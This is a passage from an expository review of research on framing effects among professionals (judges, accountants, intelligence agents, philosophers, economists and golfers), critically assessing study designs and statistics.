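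The experiments' main purpose was to compare decisions for oneself with decisions for someone else. Professionals mostly decide for other people, and several earlier studies had found that doing so weakens loss aversion, perhaps because the decision is less emotional. Mayiwar asked about half the participants in each experiment to choose for themselves and the rest to choose for a colleague or, if they were advisers, a client. Choosing for someone else had no consistent effect on risk-taking, and it did not significantly change the framing effect in any of the four main analyses.

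The advisers came closest to showing a difference, but framing affected those choosing for clients more than those choosing for themselves, which is the opposite of what we would expect if professional distance protected against it. The published correlations imply an effect of roughly 0.6 points among advisers choosing for clients and less than 0.1 among those choosing for themselves. Advisers were more cautious with a client's pension than with their own in the gain frame, but not in the loss frame. This difference could easily be chance (p = .077), and nothing similar appeared in the other experiments. Mayiwar had enough participants to detect a complete reversal of the framing effect, but not to rule out a moderate reduction.

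Mayiwar reports similar caution in an older study by Roszkowski and Snelbecker (1990), in which financial planners invested more conservatively for clients than for themselves. The two researchers attributed this to training that stresses calculated, objective decisions. But a planner who always chooses safer investments for clients may still choose differently when the same figures are presented as losses. Roszkowski and Snelbecker's paper is subtitled *Financial Planners Are Not Immune*.

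Mayiwar cites work by Fuenzalida and colleagues (2021) as evidence that public managers are also susceptible to framing. Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and found that the politicians' attitude to risk depended strongly on the frame.

### One lawsuit seen from two sides

Judges are an interesting test of framing effects because they have no personal stake in the outcome and their profession values consistency. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) tested 167 US federal magistrate judges for five common errors of judgment, including framing.

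For the framing test, the judges imagined a settlement conference just before a copyright trial. The parties were fighting over $200,000, the plaintiff had a 50% chance of winning, and each side would spend about $50,000 on lawyers if the case went to trial. Half of the judges advised the plaintiff on whether to accept $60,000, and the other half advised the defendant on whether to pay $140,000.

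| Party | Result of settling | Result of winning at trial | Result of losing at trial | Expected result of trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | +$60,000 | +$150,000 | −$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Defendant | −$140,000 | −$50,000 | −$250,000 | −$150,000 |

Rachlinski and Wistrich (2018), in *Gains, Losses, and Judges*, describe an experiment in which judges advised a plaintiff or a defendant on whether to settle. For both parties, settling was $10,000 better than the expected result of a trial, but the plaintiff was choosing between a sure gain and a gamble, and the defendant between a sure loss and a gamble. Prospect theory predicts that the plaintiff will be readier to settle. The judges' advice followed this pattern, with 40% favouring settlement when they advised the plaintiff and 25% when they advised the defendant.

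These two versions are not strictly equivalent. Every figure in the defendant's row is $200,000 lower than the one above it. If the defendant had begun the case $200,000 richer than the plaintiff, both parties would face the same possible final wealth, and a person who cared only about final wealth would give them the same advice. But the judges were not told this, and they considered different people who would end up with different amounts of money. The experiment therefore tests whether judges evaluate gains and losses from a reference point, as prospect theory holds. It does not show that a judge would change a decision if the same facts were reworded.

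A judge could also have had reasons to advise the parties differently. The $10,000 advantage is a fifth of what the plaintiff expects from a trial but only a fifteenth of what the defendant expects to lose. A company that pays $140,000 to settle a weak claim may also attract more claims. The plaintiff's choice also involves a possible loss, because losing at trial would cost $50,000 in fees. Fear of that loss could make settling more attractive regardless of how the plaintiff values the sure gain.

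Gilliland and Dunn (2008), in *Decision making in civil disputes*, separated the effect of the frame from that of the legal role. Participants read four versions of a simulated dispute, in which plaintiffs and defendants each appeared in a positive and a negative frame. Litigants in the positive frame were more willing to settle, whether they were plaintiffs or defendants, and a second experiment replicated the result. This supports the view that the frame contributed to the judges' 15-point gap, though it can't show how much of the gap came from the frame rather than other differences between the parties.

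Guthrie and colleagues concluded that judges seemed somewhat less susceptible to framing than laypeople. They compared the judges with other people who had reviewed similar problems, whereas some research on intelligence agents gave laypeople the same questionnaire under the same conditions. The smaller framing effect among judges could come from judicial experience or from the details of this case.

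### A vaccine and a bankruptcy

Rachlinski and Wistrich later tested 1,186 judges in eight experiments, giving each judge only one version of a case. Two of the experiments closely copied the disease problem.

In one experiment, 213 federal judges considered a lawsuit over a vaccine for a disease that would otherwise have killed 600 people. The manufacturer had picked a design with the same outcome as the sure programme in the disease problem, and the plaintiffs argued that it should have picked one that matched the gamble. Of the judges who read about lives saved, 91% considered the manufacturer's design the appropriate choice, compared with 74% of those who read about deaths.

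The two versions also worded the plaintiffs' argument differently. In the gain version, the plaintiffs said the alternative could have saved 400 more people. In the loss version, they said 400 people were left to die. The first argument describes a possible rescue and the second a certain number of deaths, so the 17-point gap may partly reflect that difference. The judges were also reviewing a decision someone else had already made, and could approve of it without thinking they would have made it themselves.

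The bankruptcy experiment is cleaner and closer to its participants' daily work. In it, 113 bankruptcy judges were asked to choose between two reorganisation plans for a failing hardware and carpet business whose unsecured creditors stood to lose $600,000.

| Frame | Sure plan | Risky plan | Share choosing the sure plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | $200,000 of the debt will be paid | 1/3 chance that all of it will be paid, 2/3 chance that none will | 91.8% |
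| Loss | $400,000 of the debt will remain unpaid | 1/3 chance that none will remain unpaid, 2/3 chance that all of it will | 73.3% |

The gap is 18.5 points, with a wide margin of error (about 14 points either way) because only 109 judges answered. The judges could have converted one version of the question into the other by subtracting from $600,000. Evidently not all of them did, even though they routinely decide whether a business should continue.

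Rachlinski and Wistrich acknowledge that judges could have read "at least" into the sums in the sure plan, as some readers may do in the disease problem. The plan would then actually be better in the gain frame than in the loss frame. They think framing is the more plausible explanation because framing effects appear in so many settings, but many of those settings use the same ambiguous wording, so their number does not settle which explanation is right.

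Both gaps are smaller than the 20 to 30 percentage points typical of laypeople, but most of the difference disappears when the effects are measured with Cohen's h. This is a fairer comparison because nearly all the judges chose the sure option in the gain frame. For the vaccine and bankruptcy problems, which most resemble the original, h is about 0.48 and 0.51, compared with about 0.6 for laypeople in the 49-country survey. For the settlement problem, it is about 0.32.

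### Cases in which the facts also change

In the other six experiments, Rachlinski and Wistrich used "framing" more broadly, comparing a loss with a missed gain of similar economic value. The two versions usually described different events. The table includes four such comparisons, one of them from an earlier study of administrative law judges that Rachlinski and Wistrich also describe.

| Judges' decision | Version with a missed or smaller gain | Version with a loss | Gap in points |
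|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a contractor's second year is unfair | 5% rise with 12% inflation: 0% | 7% cut with no inflation: 45% | 45 |
| A mistaken sale should be undone | Seller sold a $38,000 video game for $1: 41% | Buyer paid $38,000 for a $1 video game: 82% | 42 |
| A rent system is unfair | $50 discount for cash: 5% | $50 surcharge for using a credit card: 47% | 42 |
| A water agency acted reasonably | It cancelled an option to buy water rights: 87.4% | It cancelled rights already bought and refunded the price: 75.8% | 12 |

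Some of these gaps are more than twice as large as those for the vaccine and the bankruptcy, but none comes from a clean test of description invariance. The two versions of the salary dispute involve slightly different losses. After a 5% rise and 12% inflation, the contractor's pay buys 1.05/1.12 = 93.75% of what it used to, a fall of 6.25%, not 7%. The local economy also differs, with 12% inflation in one version and none in the other. The discount and the surcharge have the same effect only if the advertised rent is $50 higher in the discount version. If the advertised rent is the same in both, every tenant pays $50 less with the discount.

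In the video game case, a seller who puts a worthless game among high-value items at $38,000 may seem to be misleading buyers, while a seller who puts a rare game in a bargain bin has only harmed himself. Rachlinski and Wistrich concede that this could have influenced the judges, although both versions said that the mistake was mutual. They argue that such explanations are specific to each case, while all eight experiments contrast losses with missed gains. This is a reasonable argument that judges protect people from losses more readily than they help them to gain. Legal doctrine often does the same, sometimes for good reasons, since people plan around what they already have.

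Rachlinski and Wistrich asked judges to set damages for a man left blind by a hospital's negligence. The median award was $2.5 million when the negligence had blinded him, and $1.5 million when he was already blind and the negligence had prevented a cure. The final disability is the same, but a man who has been blind for years may have adapted to it. The researchers tried to prevent this interpretation by describing similar adjustments in both versions, though they accept that the judges could reasonably have seen the two harms differently.

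In both the eyesight and water cases, the difference between the two versions did not vary significantly with the number of years a judge had served. This fits the bankruptcy result, but it does not show how the same people would have answered before they became lawyers.

### Short cases and evenly matched options

Self-selection is less of a problem for the research on judges than for some of the research on physicians. Rachlinski and Wistrich handed out their questionnaires at judicial education conferences, mostly in sessions that the whole conference attended, under vague titles such as "judicial decisionmaking". Nearly everyone took part, and only about 1% refused to let the researchers use their answers. In the survey by Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues, by contrast, 3% of invited internists completed the questionnaire. Mayiwar recruited the first three Norwegian samples through the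 organisations' human resources departments and the fourth mainly through LinkedIn, which allows more self-selection.

However, none of these decisions had consequences, and the judges read at most a few paragraphs, without testimony, documents or a chance to ask questions. Mayiwar points to a 2019 meta-analysis that found no difference between real and hypothetical decisions, but that analysis concerned choices made for oneself and for others, so it can't establish that framing effects are equally large when the stakes are real.

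In court, a judge would normally hear from two lawyers, each with an incentive to describe the case in a way that suits their client. A judge who hears both that creditors will receive $200,000 and that they will lose $400,000 might be less affected by either description. Rachlinski and Wistrich doubt that this protection is reliable. In about a third of cases at least one party has no lawyer, and judges decide some applications, such as those for search warrants, after hearing only one side. Lawyers are also affected by framing, which *How Lawyers’ Intuitions Prolong Litigation* (Wistrich and Rachlinski, 2013) lists among the errors that delay settlements. In a later blog post, Rachlinski and Wistrich write that lawyers are at least as vulnerable to it as judges.

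A judge who hears both descriptions may still treat them differently. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite a 1998 study by Stanovich and West in which 31% of participants who saw both versions of the disease problem changed their preference between them. Some of them may simply have been inconsistent, as the Norwegian advisers' ratings suggest, but the result shows that seeing both descriptions does not guarantee a stable answer.

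The experiments also exaggerate how often wording would change a decision, because the researchers deliberately made the options more evenly matched than real ones often are. Both bankruptcy plans had an expected value of $200,000, so the judges had little reason to prefer either except their attitude to risk. Matching the options makes sense in a test of susceptibility, since a small influence is easiest to detect when nothing strong competes with it.

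If a change of frame shifted every judge's leaning by half a standard deviation, support for the sure option might fall from 60% to 40% in a case that divides opinion, but only from 99% to about 97% in a case where nearly all judges favor it. The same influence on each judge would change ten times as many decisions in the close case. The settlement problem produced a 15-point gap even though one option had an advantage, but that advantage was only $10,000 in a dispute over $200,000. None of the experiments on judges varied the advantage to find out how large it must be before the frame stops mattering.

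## Direct comparisons of experts with novices

Guthrie and colleagues had to compare their judges with laypeople from other studies, so they could not tell whether judicial experience or the details of the lawsuit explained the smaller effect. A better test gives experts and novices the same problems in the same experiment. Researchers have done this with intelligence agents, accountants and philosophers, partly to decide between two theories that make opposite predictions about expertise.

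### Two theories of what expertise does

Dual-process theories divide thinking into System 1, which gives quick, intuitive answers, and System 2, which is slower and can check and correct them. In these theories, a framing effect occurs when System 2 does not correct a first impression. For example, a reader recoils at "400 people will die" and picks the gamble without working out that 200 people will live. Correction should be easier for people with high numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers and probabilities, and more likely in people with high cognitive reflection, the habit of checking a first answer. An experienced accountant should therefore show a smaller framing effect than a student. *Dual Processes in Decision Making and Developmental Neuroscience* (Reyna and Brainerd, 2011) connects this expectation to a long-standing view in child psychology that reasoning improves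 as people grow up.

Reyna and Brainerd's fuzzy-trace theory instead predicts that experience will preserve or even enlarge framing effects, if those effects come from relying on gist, the simple meaning of information. The theory holds that people store this gist alongside a verbatim form, which keeps the exact words and numbers. Most adults decide by the simplest gist that distinguishes the options, even when they remember the numbers and could calculate with them. Corbin, Reyna and colleagues (2015), in *How Reasoning, Judgment, and Decision Making are Colored by Gist-based Intuition*, add that people rely more on gist as they gain experience and expertise.

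In the gain version of the disease problem, a reader reduces "200 people will be saved" to "some people will be saved", and the gamble to "some people will be saved, or none will". The only difference left is that the gamble might save nobody. Saving some people is better than saving none, so the reader picks the sure programme.

In the loss version, the sure programme becomes "some people will die" and the gamble becomes "some people will die, or none will". Now the difference is that under the gamble there might be no deaths at all. No deaths are better than some, so the reader gambles. The probabilities have dropped out, because at this level a two-thirds chance is merely something that might happen. More precise comparisons don't break the tie:

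| Comparison | Sure programme | Gamble | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gist, gain frame | Some saved | Some saved or none saved | Sure programme |
| Gist, loss frame | Some die | Some die or none die | Gamble |
| More or less | Smaller benefit, higher chance | Larger benefit, lower chance | Neither |
| Exact numbers | 200 live | 1/3 × 600 = 200 live | Neither |

The explanation holds only if readers take the gist from the wording they are given. A reader of the gain version who worked out that 400 of the 600 people would die under the sure programme could also form the gist of the loss version. She would then have one reason to choose the sure programme and another to gamble, and because the expected values are equal, the arithmetic wouldn't tell her which to choose.

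Reyna (2018), in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, explains that the exact numbers still have some influence. If the gamble offers a one-third chance of saving 630 people, its expected value is 210 lives, compared with 200 for the sure programme. Readers then prefer the sure programme less strongly, and how much less depends partly on their numeracy.

Some evidence for fuzzy-trace theory comes from experiments that delete part of the gamble's description. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* sets out the theory's predictions. Deleting the words "2/3 chance that none will be saved" removes the contrast between some and none, so the framing effect should disappear. If only those words remain, the contrast is sharper and the effect should grow. Prospect theory predicts no change in the first case, because the deleted outcome adds zero to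 the gamble's value. Experiments by Reyna and others have produced the pattern that fuzzy-trace theory predicts, although an incomplete description also leaves more to the reader's interpretation.

The metastudies by DeKay and colleagues are harder to explain with fuzzy-trace theory. The framing gap as much as doubled when a slightly risky option replaced the certain one. According to the theory, the effect should shrink if the slightly risky option also carries a small chance of saving nobody, because both options then have the same gist. Fuzzy-trace theory may therefore explain much of the standard disease problem but not all of risky-choice framing.

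The prediction about experience began with research on children. *Fuzzy-Trace Theory and Framing Effects in Children's Risky Decision Making* reports an experiment on preschoolers, second graders and fifth graders, in which the younger children paid attention to differences in quantity and showed no framing effect, while the older children showed one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that framing is simply a failure to reason maturely. But the changes between ages 5 and 11 may have little to do with how a new graduate changes over ten years of professional work, so the prediction about experience needs to be tested on adults.

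### Intelligence agents

In *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2014) gave 30 risky-choice problems, in gain and loss frames, to intelligence agents, college students and adults who had finished college. The agents showed a larger framing effect than the students and were more confident in their choices. The other adults were generally as biased as the students, and sometimes more so, but less biased than the agents.

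*Intelligence Agents May Be Prone to Irrational Decision Making*, an Association for Psychological Science press release about the experiment, reports the difference mainly in the loss frame, where the agents were more willing than the students to take risks with human lives. It gives the number of agents as only 36. According to the association's *Spooky Judgments*, they were volunteers from one unnamed federal agency, mostly special agents with an average of seven years' service there.

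Giving each agent 30 problems makes the individual scores more reliable, but it doesn't make a sample of 36 agents more representative of their profession. The agents' average alone has a margin of error of about a third of a standard deviation either way, before counting any error in the students' average. A statistically significant difference in so small a group is also likely to overstate the true difference. The experiment is good evidence that these agents were not protected from framing effects, but weaker evidence that intelligence work makes people more susceptible to them.

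Besides having more experience than the students, the agents had chosen a dangerous career, and an agency had selected them for it. The researchers chose the adults who had finished college to resemble the students. These adults had not worked in intelligence but sometimes showed more bias than the students, so age or general experience may account for part of the agents' result. Comparing new recruits with long-serving agents at the same agency would better isolate the effect of the work.

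Reyna, Chick and colleagues also tested their explanation directly. An experimental manipulation derived from fuzzy-trace theory made the students show as much bias as the agents. We would expect this if the agents already relied on gist more than the students did, but it does not prove that they did, because two groups can be equally biased for different reasons.

### Accountants

*High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased* (Reyna, Roue and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, with 259 certified public accountants and 648 college students. Accountants are a demanding test for fuzzy-trace theory because they learn about expected value in training, pass a licensing examination that involves calculation, and work with figures every day. The accountants in the sample had practised for an average of 11 years, and about four in five worked mainly in audit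 or tax.

Each participant answered two problems, one about a deadly disease and one about a business. About half read the disease problem in a gain frame and the business problem in a loss frame, and the rest read the reverse. The topics differed so that participants could not easily see that the researchers were testing the effect of the wording. The instructions also stated that every number was exact, so that participants would not read a number as "at least" that many.

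In this cross-domain design, comparing each person's two answers shows how often people switch, but someone might reasonably take more risks with money than with lives. Comparing different people who read the same problem in different frames is a cleaner test of description invariance. Both comparisons showed a framing effect in accountants and students.

| Participants | Chose the gamble, gain frame | Chose the gamble, loss frame | Gap in points |
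|---|---|---|---|
| 259 accountants | 42.4% | 78.3% | 35.9 |
| 648 students | 29.6% | 64.5% | 34.9 |

The accountants took more risks than the students in both frames, but the frame shifted both groups by almost the same amount. The two shifts differed by one point, with a margin of error of about 9 points (p = .85 for the interaction between frame and group). The framing effect might therefore be a few points smaller in accountants than in these students, but the data rule out a reduction by half.

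Reyna and colleagues also found no sign that the accountants' familiarity with business helped them with the business problem in particular. Framing effects were slightly smaller for that problem than for the disease problem, but this was equally true of the students.

The result only weakly supports fuzzy-trace theory, because the theory predicts that experience will either preserve or enlarge the framing effect. Equal effects in experts and novices are also consistent with prospect theory, as long as accountancy training doesn't change the curvature of the value function. Only a larger effect in experts would clearly favour fuzzy-trace theory, and the best evidence of a larger effect is still the experiment on 36 intelligence agents.

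### How to read the accountants who answered consistently

Reyna and colleagues report that 49% of the accountants chose consistently, taking either the sure option both times or the gamble both times. Of those who switched, 113 took the sure option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame, while 20 did the opposite. The switching was therefore not random, since careless mistakes would have produced about equal numbers in each direction.

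The 49% consistency rate also doesn't show that half the accountants had a settled attitude to risk. In one frame 42.4% gambled, and in the other 78.3% did. If an accountant's answer to one problem didn't help predict the answer to the other, we would still expect about 33% (0.424 × 0.783) to gamble twice and about 12% (0.576 × 0.217) to take the sure option twice. About 46% would then be consistent by chance, only a few points below the actual rate. For the students, the same calculation gives 44%, and 42% were consistent.

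The accountants were also more confident than the students when choosing between losses, averaging 3.42 on a five-point scale compared with 3.03. The difference was not significant for gains. Like the agents, the accountants were at least as confident as the novices but no less affected by the wording. Asking experts how sure they are will therefore not reveal much about whether the wording influenced their answers.

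### Framing and the cognitive reflection test

The cognitive reflection test measures whether people check an obvious answer before giving it. In its best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

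Reyna and colleagues gave all participants this puzzle and two others. If framing effects come from unchecked intuition, people who solve more of the puzzles should show a smaller gap.

| Puzzles solved | Accountants: gamble for gains | Accountants: gamble for losses | Gap | Students: gamble for gains | Students: gamble for losses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5% | 80.4% | 32.9 | 33.7% | 52.3% | 18.6 |
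| 1 | 48.2% | 78.5% | 30.3 | 29.7% | 67.9% | 38.2 |
| 2 | 24.9% | 81.2% | 56.3 | 30.3% | 65.8% | 35.5 |
| 3 | 49.6% | 74.5% | 24.9 | 24.5% | 68.1% | 43.6 |

The framing effect was significant in all eight groups. Among the students, it was largest for those who solved every puzzle and smallest for those who solved none. The accountants showed no clear trend.

Much of the variation among the accountants seems more likely to be due to chance than to reflection. Those with perfect scores did have the smallest gap, which a defender of dual-process theory could cite, but there were only about 80 of them, and their gap has a margin of error of about 15 points. It is also hard to see why reflection would help people who solved three puzzles but make those who solved two so much worse.

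The students' pattern is more regular, and Reyna and colleagues suggest that reflection may sometimes strengthen a gist-based intuition instead of correcting it. Inattention could produce the same pattern. A student who hurries through the questionnaire for course credit will probably get the puzzles wrong, and will also choose more randomly between the sure option and the gamble. Random choices move the share choosing the gamble towards 50% in both frames, which shrinks the gap between them. If so, the low scorers showed a smaller framing effect because they paid less attention, not because they were more rational.

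The two groups scored almost identically on the test, and well above average. About a third of each group solved all three puzzles, compared with 17% of the 3,428 people in 35 earlier studies. The experiment can therefore show that numerate and reflective people still have large framing effects, but not how they compare with people who struggle with numbers. The best available benchmark for that comparison is the usual gap of 20 to 30 points in disease-type problems. The accountants' gap was 36 points, which doesn't suggest that they were less susceptible to framing.

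### When the numbers favour one option

The two options in a standard framing problem have the same expected value, so calculating it does not settle the choice. Reyna and colleagues therefore added the Allais paradox, in which one option has a higher expected value. The paradox is not a framing effect, because its two problems contain different gambles, but fuzzy-trace theory explains both in the same way.

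In the first problem, people choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, they choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. In both problems, the riskier option's expected value is $390,000 higher. The second problem is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. Under expected utility theory, removing the same chance of the same prize from both options should not change anyone's preference.

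Among the accountants, 54.9% preferred the riskier option in the first problem and 85.2% in the second, compared with 54.2% and 90.2% of the students. In the first problem, the gist is a choice between "some money" and "some money or none", which favours the certain million. In the second, both options might pay nothing, so people compare $5 million with $1 million, and the chances of winning look almost the same.

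More of the accountants took the risk in the first Allais problem (54.9%) than in the gain-framed problems (42.4%), although both offer a choice between a certain gain and a gamble that might pay nothing. Reyna and colleagues emphasise that the Allais gamble differs in having a higher expected value. Exact figures and gist therefore seem to influence the same choice, and a clear numerical advantage can partly offset the influence of gist.

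Preferring the certain million can be reasonable. Reyna notes that if these were retirement investments, a few people who chose the gamble would end up with nothing, which an average would not show. She argues more generally that relying on gist often leads to healthier and safer decisions. These are good reasons for caution, but they don't justify avoiding a risk when an outcome is worded as lives saved and taking it when the same outcome is worded as deaths.

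### Philosophers who had time to reflect

Training in argument and explicit encouragement to think again might protect people from framing effects even if numeracy and a reflective habit do not. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested this in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. Philosophers seem well placed to resist framing because they practise spotting arguments that depend on wording, and earlier researchers had found that they do unusually well on the cognitive reflection test.

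Each participant read two problems about saving lives, one in each frame. The problems concerned a disease expected to kill 800 people and a nuclear meltdown expected to kill 600. The cleanest comparison uses only the first problem each person answered.

| Participants | Chose the gamble, "saved" | Chose the gamble, "die" | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% | 47 |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% | 40 |

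The philosophers' gap was 7 points larger, but the difference was not significant. Its margin of error is about 10 points, so the true effect among philosophers could be slightly smaller than among other academics or considerably larger. Both gaps are close to the 50 points in the original disease problem and well above the usual 20 to 30. The other academics were also highly educated, so the study compares one kind of expert with others and includes no laypeople.

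Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and to think about how they would respond to "different ways of describing the case". After each problem, there was a 15-second delay before the question appeared. The participants asked to reflect spent a median of 77 seconds on the first framing problem, compared with 45 seconds for the rest, but their framing effect was no smaller.

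The reflection period did not reduce the effect of "saved" and "die", but it did change some other moral judgments. Participants also judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. Among those told to reflect, 39% judged the two versions equally good or bad, compared with 54% of the others.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found no smaller framing effect among the 62% of philosophers who said they were familiar with framing effects and loss aversion, the 13% who considered themselves experts on the subject, or those who said they already had a stable opinion. The result for familiarity is fairly solid because it is based on about 300 people. Only about 65 were self-described experts, so the margin of error on their framing gap is more than 20 points, and even a substantial benefit could have gone unnoticed.

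Philosophers' expertise also differs from a bankruptcy judge's, because philosophers discuss imaginary rescues but don't carry them out and learn whether they chose well. Someone who decides similar cases every week and sees the results might develop better habits. But the accountants and agents had years of practical experience and did no better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis, which found that the kind of participant made no significant difference to the size of framing effects.

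### Where numeracy does help

The evidence that numeracy protects people from framing effects comes mainly from studies of attribute framing. *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect* (Peters and Levin, 2008) describes an experiment that Peters and other colleagues published in 2006. Participants rated the performance of five psychology students from their exam scores, on a scale from −3 (very poor) to +3 (very good). Emily's score, for example, was given as either 74% correct or 26% incorrect. Participants gave higher ratings when they saw the percentage correct, but the difference was smaller among the more numerate. This held after the researchers controlled for self-reported SAT scores, so general academic ability did not seem to explain it.

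A master's thesis that Peters supervised then found no such benefit in risky-choice problems. To find out why, Peters and Levin gave 108 marketing students five problems modelled on the disease problem. Each student first stated a preference between the two options and later rated each option separately, always in the same frame. Peters and Levin could then treat the rating of the sure option as an attribute-framing task, since "200 will be saved" describes a single outcome with no gamble beside it.

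| Rating (average of three problems) | Less numerate students | More numerate students |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option alone, positive frame (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Sure option alone, negative frame (−3 to +3) | −0.54 | −0.05 |
| Preference for the gamble, positive frame (1 to 7) | 2.92 | 3.11 |
| Preference for the gamble, negative frame (1 to 7) | 4.21 | 4.11 |

When students rated the sure option alone, the frame shifted the less numerate students' ratings by 1.27 points and the more numerate students' by only 0.40. When they had to choose between the sure option and a gamble, the shifts were 1.29 and 1.00 points. The frame significantly affected both groups' preferences, and the difference between the groups fell just short of significance (p = .07). Across all five problems, the difference was further from significance. Numeracy helped students evaluate the sure option alone, but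 much of the benefit disappeared when they had to compare it with a gamble.

The table leaves out two problems because the frame had no significant effect on preferences in them. Peters and Levin dropped them after seeing this result, which makes the p-value of .07 harder to interpret. But the two problems are still informative, because the gamble had a higher expected value than the sure option in both. As with the accountants in the Allais problem, people seem to rely less on the wording when they have a numerical reason to prefer one option.

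This suggests why numeracy helps with exam scores but not with the disease problem. A numerate reader who sees "26% incorrect" can work out that 74% is correct, and she can judge the score because she knows roughly how good 74% is. In the disease problem, she can just as easily work out that 400 deaths means 200 survivors, but she has no familiar standard for deciding whether to gamble. The expected values are also equal, so her choice may depend on which gist she notices first.

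Numeracy can even create a bias. Reyna and colleagues describe research in which people rated a bet with a 7/36 chance of winning $9 and a 29/36 chance of losing 5 cents as more attractive than the same bet with no loss, although it is plainly worse. Numerate people showed this preference more strongly. Peters and her co-authors suggested that numerate people get stronger feelings from comparing numbers, so $9 seems more impressive to them next to a loss of 5 cents. Comparing figures misleads people here, although it improves their judgment of Emily's exam.

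The Geneva surveys cast some doubt on the idea that numeracy protects people from attribute framing in general, because the framing gap was as large among doctors as among patients, even though doctors presumably handle percentages better. However, the task was harder than rating an exam. As in the disease problem, the subtraction is easy but doesn't settle the judgment, because a doctor who converts survival rates into mortality rates must still decide whether two more survivors per hundred is a large improvement.

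### Why the design affects the benefit of reflection

Dual-process theory's prediction that numeracy and reflection reduce framing is most likely to hold when the same person sees both versions of a problem and can make the two answers agree. Numerate people should notice more easily that the versions are equivalent, and reflective people should be more willing to change their answer. A study that shows each participant both versions together may therefore find that these abilities reduce framing, while a study that shows each participant only one finds no benefit, without either result being wrong.

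The accountants and the philosophers each saw one gain frame and one loss frame, but the philosophers' two problems were more alike. The accountants moved from a disease to a business or the reverse, and the framing effect was no smaller in their second problem. The philosophers moved between a disease and a nuclear meltdown, both of which offered a choice between saving some lives for certain and gambling on all of them. In the second problem, their choices shifted towards the ones people had made in the opposite frame. For example, someone who had just chosen the sure option when it was worded as "saved" was more likely to choose it again when it was worded as "die".

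Schwitzgebel and Cushman interpret this as anchoring, in which the first frame still influences the second choice. Alternatively, people may try to be consistent only when two problems look alike. The philosophers' greater training in logic made no difference, since the shift was about as large among the other academics. The instruction to imagine other descriptions did not help either, perhaps because imagining that a case could be described differently is less effective than writing out the other version and answering it.

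## Evidence from real professional decisions

The accountants, intelligence agents and philosophers had nothing to gain or lose from their answers. In *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?*, Pope and Schweitzer (2011) describe a common objection to such experiments, that competition, large stakes and experience should eliminate the biases people show in questionnaires. To test this objection, researchers need professionals whose decisions have real consequences for them, and a difference in wording or labelling that doesn't change the outcomes. An economics conference met both conditions. Professional golf meets the first, but meets the second only loosely.

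### Economists registering for a conference

Experimental economists know the research on framing, so it should be hard to influence them this way. In *Are Experimental Economists Prone to Framing Effects?*, Gächter, Orzen and colleagues (2007) tested 120 researchers, mostly economists, who had submitted papers to a 2006 conference in Nottingham. The registration fee rose by $50 after 10 July. Half of the researchers, chosen at random, received an acceptance email reminding them that the "discounted conference fee for early registration" was available until that date. The other half received an email saying that the fee would include "a penalty for late registration" after that date. The emails were otherwise the same, and the recipients didn't know they were in an experiment.

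| Participants | Registered early, discount wording | Registered early, penalty wording | Change with penalty wording, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior (student fee) | 67% of 18 | 93% of 27 | +26 |
| Senior (faculty fee) | 88% of 43 | 81% of 32 | −7 |
| All | 82% of 61 | 86% of 59 | +4 |

The wording made a significant difference to the junior researchers (p = .045) but not to the senior ones. Gächter and colleagues conclude that junior experimental economists are prone to framing effects and senior ones are not. If they are right, expertise may protect against framing more than the results for accountants and philosophers suggest. The evidence also comes from people spending real money.

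However, the result is fragile. Only eight junior researchers registered late, six with the discount wording and two with the penalty wording. If one of the six had registered on time, the p-value would have been about .10. The sample as a whole also showed no significant effect, and testing subgroups makes a false positive more likely. The difference between juniors and seniors was significant in a regression that also accounted for sex and location, but the regression as a whole was not significant (p = .088).

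The experiment also cannot show that the senior researchers were immune to framing. Their 7-point difference has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, so the penalty wording could have raised their early registration by 9 or 10 points and the effect could have gone undetected. They may also have cared less about $50, particularly if a university or a grant was paying, which would give them little reason to respond to either description of the charge, whatever their expertise.

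Gächter and colleagues classify the experiment as goal framing, which usually has very small effects, another reason to suspect that 26 points is an overestimate. The two reminders are also only roughly equivalent. Neither gives the size of the price difference, and "discount" implies that the later price is the normal one, while "penalty" implies that the earlier one is.

### Why par resembles a frame

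Professional golfers make far more decisions than conference delegates, with far more money at stake. In the tournaments that Pope and Schweitzer studied, the player who takes the fewest strokes over 72 holes wins. Each hole also has a par of three, four or five strokes, roughly the number a professional needs to finish it. A birdie is one stroke under par, and a bogey is one over.

Par doesn't affect who wins, since only the total number of strokes counts. A missed putt normally adds one stroke, whether the putt was for birdie or par. But a golfer who misses a birdie putt usually still makes par, while one who misses a par putt usually makes a bogey. If golfers treat par as their reference point, the first miss is a forgone gain and the second is a loss.

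Pope and Schweitzer's model shows how loss aversion around par could affect putting accuracy. A birdie is worth 1, par 0 and a bogey −λ, where λ measures loss aversion. Concentrating harder raises the chance of holing a putt but takes effort, so a golfer concentrates until the extra effort outweighs the expected benefit. Holing a birdie putt gains 1 − 0 = 1, and holing a par putt gains 0 − (−λ) = λ. If λ is 2, each extra percentage point of accuracy is worth twice as much on a par putt, so golfers should try harder on par putts and hole more of them. If λ is 1, they should try equally hard on both.

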